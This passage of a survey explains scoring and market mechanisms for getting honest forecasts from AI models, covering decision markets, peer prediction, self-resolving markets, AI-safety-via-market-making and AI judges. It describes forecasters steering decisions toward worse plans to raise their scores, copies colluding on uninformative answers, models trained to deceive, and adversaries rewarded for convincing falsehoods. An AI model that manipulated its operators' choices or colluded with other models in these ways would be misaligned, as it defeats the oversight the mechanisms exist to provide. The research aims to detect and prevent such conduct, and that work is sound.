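Often a forecast matters only because somebody will act on it. The operator can then ask what would happen under each possible action. Hudson explains that this removes the original problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the market version, a decision market, as a set of conditional markets, one for each action, and a rule for choosing an action from their prices.

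Forecasters can influence the choice, which creates a new difficulty. Hudson recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm, who introduced the problem in 2010. Adapted to the bank, the example has a regulator choose between two rescue plans. Plan A would save the bank with probability 50%, and plan B with probability 25%. The regulator always takes the plan with the better forecast and pays the forecaster the log score for that plan.

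If the forecaster is honest, the regulator takes plan A, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If it gives plan A only a 20% chance and reports honestly on plan B, the regulator takes plan B. The expected score is then

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The forecaster gains by steering the regulator towards the worse plan, because failure is easier to predict there. Its false report on plan A is not penalized, since nobody sees how plan A would have turned out. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper scoring rules fail here because the operator can observe the result of only one decision.

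Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) solves the problem for a single forecaster if the operator always takes the action with the best forecast. The operator can avoid this limitation by letting an expert choose the action and paying the expert in proportion to the benefit, but must then put a value on every outcome.

Another solution is to randomize the decision. The operator gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the payment for the chosen action by its probability. Suppose the regulator takes the plan with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other plan 1% of the time. The unlikely plan's score counts 100 times as much when the regulator takes it, which offsets its rarity. The forecaster's expected payment is therefore the sum of its scores on both plans, whichever one it makes more likely. Lying about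 plan A now lowers that payment by 0.22.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* points out that forecasters don't need to know the decision rule, provided they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies randomized decision markets to several learning agents. The drawback of randomization is that the regulator must sometimes choose a plan it believes is worse. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and may not know the exact probability of taking it. In training, very small probabilities also require very large amounts of data.

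### Joint scoring

Hudson avoids the impossibility result by using at least two forecasters and rewarding each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards sum to zero, so making the outcome more predictable doesn't help a forecaster, because it raises the others' scores too.

The operator also needs a suitable decision rule. In the simplest version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. Suppose two forecasters know the true probabilities for the rescue plans:

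- If both are honest, the regulator takes plan A, and both expect a payment of zero.
- If one gives plan A only 20%, the honest forecast of 50% still leads the regulator to take plan A. The liar expects to lose 0.22.
- If both give plan A 20%, the regulator takes plan B, and both expect zero. Either one can then gain 0.22 by telling the truth about plan A, so this is not an equilibrium.
- If one gives plan B 60%, the regulator takes plan B. The liar expects to lose 0.25 to an honest rival.

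Hudson's theorem generalizes the example. With two or more forecasters, the operator takes its preferred action in every equilibrium, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasters have no incentive to lie about the other actions, though they may have no strict incentive to be accurate either. Another theorem shows that only zero-sum payments can achieve this with a symmetric rule.

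If the operator also wants accurate forecasts for actions it doesn't take, it can randomize among the actions it would find acceptable. It then never has to risk a disastrous action, as it would if it used a single forecaster and randomized among all actions.

Hudson tested joint scoring in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions with the best predicted outcomes, and training let the models learn from how their forecasts affected that choice. Without joint scoring, the models became accurate about the actions their forecasts led the decision maker to choose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

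In a second test, joint scoring also reduced manipulation that models had already learned. When the two competing forecasts came from one model with different parts of its network randomly switched off, joint scoring reduced manipulation faster and by more than removing the incentive to manipulate did.

The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves differing information and realistic environments to future work. Both forecasts in the experiment came from the same model, so the results provide little evidence about competition between models from different developers. Coordination is another weakness, because copies that always give the same forecasts receive zero whatever they report, as in a wagering mechanism.

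### When demand depends on the price

A price can influence itself without any depositors if it affects how much traders want to buy. For example, a contract might pay 1 if its own closing price is below 50%. Everyone would want to buy below 50%, where the contract is worth 1, and sell at 50% or above, where it is worth nothing, so no price balances buyers and sellers.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) solves this problem by requiring each trader's demand to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 49% and sells at 51% must then do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can't respond to arbitrarily small differences in price.

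Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a suitable price. Define an adjustment that adds the traders' net demand to the current price and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

new price = old price + net demand.

Because demand is continuous, this adjustment has a fixed point. Net demand is zero there unless traders still want to buy at a price of 1 or sell at a price of 0, and neither trade can earn them anything. The theorem also applies to prices on many propositions at once.

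The bank fits this description. If traders' net demand is f(p) − p, the difference between the actual probability and the price, the new price is f(p). The fixed points are again 10%, 60% and 90%. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one such price exists, but it doesn't determine which one the market reaches.

Garrabrant and colleagues use this method to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory can't represent such uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. The classical argument for that theory is that a reasoner who violates it will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a bookmaker can arrange such bets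 by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

Their weaker standard applies only to traders that a reasonably fast computer program can imitate, meaning one that runs on day n in time at most polynomial in n. Each day the reasoner announces prices for mathematical statements, while a slow process keeps adding to a list of proved theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The possible gains and losses are the values of the trader's holdings in every scenario that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

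The algorithm that achieves this has three parts:

- A budgeting program scales down each trader's bets so that it can't lose more than a fixed amount.
- A trading firm combines all the budgeted traders into one, with smaller weights for those later in the list. If any trader could exploit the prices, so could the firm.
- A market maker searches for prices close to a fixed point, at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) on day n. Its total gain therefore stays below 1, however long the market runs.

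Because nobody can exploit the prices, they have many useful properties. The price of each statement converges, since otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, their prices approach 1 even when each proof takes far longer to find. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

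A logical inductor can also handle statements about its own prices. For a series of statements of the form "the price of this statement on day n is below 80%", the inductor's prices approach 80%. They end up so close to 80% that no fast trader can profit by guessing whether a given price will be below it.

The criterion doesn't determine a unique set of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones, the result is still a logical inductor. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how bad the prices can be on a particular day. Their algorithm also uses the first suitable prices its search finds. For a statement such as "the price of this statement is above 50%", prices of 0 and 1 are both correct once announced, so the order of the search could decide whether the statement is true.

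Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use, since it is extremely slow and its guarantees mostly concern the distant future. But the operator of a small AI market could find prices in the same way, by asking each model how much it would buy or sell at a range of prices, connecting the answers smoothly, and calculating where total purchases equal total sales. This would also show when several prices are possible, in which case the operator would need one of the selection methods above. The operator may also need one for questions whose true answer is never revealed by any event.

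## Questions that are never settled by events

Every payment described in the earlier sections depends on an outcome. If nobody ever learns the outcome, a share is worth only what the next trader will pay for it, and a model gains nothing by betting on the truth.

People ask AI models many questions that are never settled by events. Some concern the distant future, such as whether a protocol will still be in use in 2100. Others are counterfactual, such as whether attackers would have found a flaw if a company had not delayed a release, or moral, such as whether the company should have warned its customers. Some claims could be checked only by a full audit of the code, which is too expensive. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) give two more examples in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, the effects of a government policy and whether a social media post is misinformation.

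An operator has to replace the missing outcome with other models' reports, the last market price, a judge's opinion, or a check of a few randomly chosen questions.

### Payment for agreement

The simplest rule pays a model 1 if its answer matches another model's and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, two models run independent tests for a flaw, each test is right 80% of the time, and the prior probability of a flaw is 50%. If one model's test finds a flaw, the probability that the other's does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The table shows a model's average payment.

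| The other model | Payment for reporting one's own finding | Payment for always saying "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its finding | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Always says "no flaw" | 0.50 | 1 |

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, because each model does best to report its finding if the other model does the same. Both models always saying "no flaw" is also an equilibrium, and it earns them a higher reward even though their answers contain no information.

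If flaws are rare, honest reporting isn't an equilibrium. With a prior of 10%, when one model's test finds a flaw, the probability that the other test found one is only 38.5%. The first model therefore earns 0.615 on average by hiding its finding and 0.385 by reporting it, so the rule discourages the surprising warnings that an operator most needs.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, corrects this. The operator uses one model's report to forecast the other's, and pays the first model for the improvement in the forecast:

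ln P(peer's report, given own report) − ln P(peer's report).

In the example with rare flaws, the peer reports a flaw 26% of the time, and the operator starts from that forecast. The operator raises it to 38.5% if the model reports a flaw and lowers it to 21.6% if the model reports none. A model that has found a flaw now expects to gain 0.037 by reporting it and to lose 0.036 by hiding it. Honesty is optimal because the log score is proper and an honest report makes the operator's forecast of the peer's report match the model's own.

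However, the empty equilibrium, in which both models always answer "no flaw", still exists. If the operator doesn't adjust its forecasts, each model earns 0.057 every time this way, whereas two honest models earn 0.013 on average.

### Rules under which honesty pays more

Later rules measure how closely the reports are related over many similar questions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a payment based on a determinant. For each pair of models, the operator counts four combinations of answers in a batch of questions and calculates

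(both "flaw") × (both "no flaw") − (only first "flaw") × (only second "flaw").

It does the same for a second batch and pays the product of the two results. The table shows the average counts in a batch of 100 releases when the prior probability of a flaw is 50%.

| Reports | Both "flaw" | Only first | Only second | Both "no flaw" | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models report their findings | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 900 |
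| One reports its finding, the other guesses | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Both always say "no flaw" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both say "flaw" if the version number is odd | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |

A constant answer now earns nothing. Two models that both report the opposite of what they found still earn as much as two honest ones, because the counts are the same. Chen and colleagues prove that no strategy earns a model more than honesty, whatever the others do, but their assumptions exclude the case in the last row. They require each model's report to depend only on its own finding, and the findings to be independent given the truth.

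They consider independence natural because the models run separately, but separate models share many errors. Like the version number, a misconception they all share makes their answers agree for a reason unrelated to the truth, and the rule rewards them for agreeing.

In one experiment, three models with about 7 billion parameters each judged proposed answers, then adjusted their judgments over ten rounds of payments. Their majority vote was 87.0% accurate on ARC-Challenge, compared with 78.0% for the best of four other methods, and 70.7% accurate on MMLU, compared with 60.0%. On GPQA, a hard science test with four options per question, it was 22.5% accurate, below the 25% expected from guessing.

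The weakest model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57.2% to 86.2%, and all three models ended within about a point of each other. Models that had only learned to agree could produce the same pattern. The experiment didn't include a comparison that rewarded the same three models for agreement alone, so it doesn't show how much the determinant contributed.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the logarithmic rule to written answers. A small language model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is with and without seeing another's. If everyone shares a prior, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. This result assumes that the expert is also a player that maximizes its own score. If all participants gave the same empty answer, such an expert would learn to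 predict it without seeing another participant's answer, and the rewards would fall to zero.

In their main training test, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and received no training of its own. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers worked less well.

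Peer prediction worked best when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone relies more on the witness, so the witness's honesty has more effect on whether the juror gets it right.

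Two results limit what the method can do for unsettled questions. First, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Second, honest models score higher than deceivers only when enough of the participants are honest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceivers scored higher once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceivers.

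### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers also use agreement as a training reward. They sample several answers from one model and reward those that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, such training drives the probability of the most common answer to 1 even if that answer is wrong.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse of this kind. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then got worse after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. Only models specialized in mathematics showed lasting benefits from majority rewards.

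Rewarding a model for matching the majority answer often works nearly as well as rewarding it for correct answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to training on many questions at once. At typical batch sizes, each question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. Wrong majority answers therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions. In five models, the average change from majority rewards pointed in the same direction as the change from correct answers, within the margin of error.

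The researchers then corrupted the correct rewards. Reversing up to 30% of them at random preserved the direction, but reversing the same share by applying one rule to every question destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues expect agreement between models to fail as a substitute for the truth when the models share a misconception. Even in mathematics, training on correct answers produced better final results than training on agreement.

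### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that a market that pays out at its own closing price is a bubble without any fundamental value. It describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organizers settled at final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had expected a normal settlement, so its accuracy is not evidence about how markets perform when traders know they will be paid at the closing price.

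Srinivasan and colleagues designed a version in which honesty is an equilibrium:

- Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and report once.
- After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability α.
- The last report serves as the reference. Shares pay that probability instead of 0 or 1.
- The last k traders receive a flat fee instead of a score.

In the earlier LMSR example, a trader paid 91.6 for 138.6 shares and raised the price from 50% to 80%. If the last report is 90%, the shares pay 0.90 each and the trader gains 33.1.

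Without the flat fee, a trader would have a reason to mislead. If the next report were the reference, a trader could exaggerate, pull that report towards its own, and profit from the agreement. Evidence from k later traders dilutes the trader's influence on the reference. With tests that are right 80% of the time, the theorem requires k to be at least 6. If the operator also wants to score 20 traders on average, it sets α at 1/26. Each trader then has a 79% chance of receiving a score, and none knows whether it will be among the last six.

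The proof assumes that traders are rational, share a prior, and have signals that are independent given the truth. Each signal must carry some minimum amount of information but not be overwhelming. Everyone repeating the opening price is still an equilibrium, but traders earn zero because nobody improves on that price, and they would earn more by all reporting honestly. The paper contains no experiment.

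The independence assumption is hard to meet with language models. Ten copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.70 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, far fewer than the six later traders needed for each trader.

A shared bias also makes the payments penalize accurate models. Suppose a misconception leads most models to assign a false claim a 90% probability. One model correctly lowers the price to 20%, but the next trader restores it to 90%, where the market closes. The model that lowered the price loses 114.6, whereas it would have gained 207.9 if an event had settled the question. The operator can reduce this risk by having participants it trusts trade last, but they then act as judges.

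### Predicting a judge's eventual view

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal *AI safety via market making* explicitly makes a human the judge. One model, the market maker, predicts what the human will think about a question at the end of a procedure. A second model, the adversary, produces an argument meant to move the human's view as far as possible from that prediction. This procedure can settle any question on which a human can form a view, including a moral one.

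Suppose the market maker predicts that a human will put the chance of a flaw in a release at 20%. The adversary points to a suspicious line of code, which raises the human's estimate to 90%. Through training, the market maker learns to predict 90% from the start. The adversary now does better by showing that the program never runs that line, which lowers the estimate to 5%. If no further argument would change the human's mind, the prediction settles at 5%. In equilibrium, the market maker therefore predicts what the human would think after hearing every argument that matters, so the human doesn't have to hear them all each time.

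The adversary can also use the market maker's answers to easier questions. A human who can't sum a long list can check whether the totals of its two halves add up to the total of the whole. If the market maker is right about shorter lists, the adversary can expose any wrong total for a longer one.

The main objection is that a stable opinion can be false. If the human can't follow the explanation that the line never runs, the prediction settles at 90%. The adversary is rewarded for changing minds, so it gains as much from a convincing falsehood as from a correct argument, unless somebody can present an equally convincing rebuttal. The equilibrium argument also assumes that training finds all the important arguments and produces a market maker that really tries to predict the human. Hubinger considers the scheme a good target for training, but not a guarantee that a model will learn to pursue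 it.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version without a human. A model answered a question and stated a probability. A copy of the model then wrote an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, and the model revised its answer. This repeated until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the model had answered ten times. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the model's first answer to its last.

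| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Qwen3 models | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Five OpenAI models | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Four Llama 3 models | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

Scruples and ETHICS contain moral judgments, so accuracy on them means agreement with human labels. Results varied widely within each model family. On the justice questions, Qwen3 14B gained 20 points, while the largest Qwen3 model gained 0.4. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because small ones can't use the arguments well and large ones have less room to improve.

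Neither copy gained or lost anything in this test, and no training took place, so the results provide little evidence about the equilibrium Hubinger described. The baseline was a single first answer, and the test did not include a model that reconsidered the question equally often without an opponent. Some of the improvement could come from the extra reasoning alone.

### AI judges

AI models can settle a market when the event has happened but nobody wants to pay a person to verify it. Kota (2026) tested this in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, using 1,189 Kalshi questions with known answers. Three models (GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) received the same search results and decided whether each event had occurred.

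Individually, the models were right 81.2% to 82.4% of the time. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 83.4%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.53 and 0.69. Accuracy also depended on the subject, with the weighted vote right on 92.9% of sports questions and 58.0% of questions about companies.

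When the models read each other's reasoning before a final vote, accuracy was only 76.1%. Only 88 answers changed during the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which doesn't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The first-round answers must already have been less accurate than those in the independent test, and the reason is unclear.

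Agreement between the models was a good guide to which decisions to trust.

| Independent votes | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, lower average confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split | 211 | 57.8% |

An operator could accept the first group and send the rest, 53% of the questions, to people. Sending only the split votes would give people fewer questions to review, but they would not see the 114 of 203 wrong decisions that were unanimous.

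An unreliable judge also distorts prices before settlement, because traders bet on the judge's decision rather than the event. Suppose a judge errs at random on 17% of questions. A trader who is 95% sure of "yes" expects the judge to say "yes" with probability 0.95 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.80, so it stops buying when the price reaches 80%. If the error rate were 2%, the trader would keep buying up to 93%.

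An operator who knows the error rate can correct for random mistakes, but Kota's examples suggest that many mistakes are systematic. In one, the S&P 500 had passed a certain level, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models concluded that it had not. Traders who know that a judge treats missing reports as a "no" can profit by betting "no" on events that they believe took place but were poorly reported.

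### Checking a random sample

If a reliable check exists but is expensive, the operator can apply it to a small random sample. Suppose the operator collects forecasts on 1,000 claims, then draws 50 at random, has experts check them, and pays models only for their forecasts on those 50. A model that doesn't know which claims will be drawn maximizes its expected payment by being honest about all of them. At $200 per check, the checking costs $10,000 instead of $200,000.

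The saving weakens the incentive to forecast honestly, because each forecast now has only a 5% chance of affecting the payment. A reason to lie that is one-twentieth as strong can therefore produce the same distortion. As in a randomized decision market, the operator can offset this by dividing every payment by its probability, but this makes gains and losses 20 times as large. The trade that risked 91.6 in the LMSR would risk 1,832, more than most participants' budgets would allow.

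The operator can check some kinds of claims more often, such as those on which the models disagree, if it adjusts each payment for the probability of a check. Every claim must have some chance of being checked, including those on which the models agree, because checking unanimous answers is the only way to find errors that every model shares.

A sample of questions chosen for checking can't include those that no check can answer. The operator could mix these with checkable questions and hope that models treat both kinds alike, but a model can easily recognize a moral question or a forecast for 2100, and its payment wouldn't depend on how it answered.
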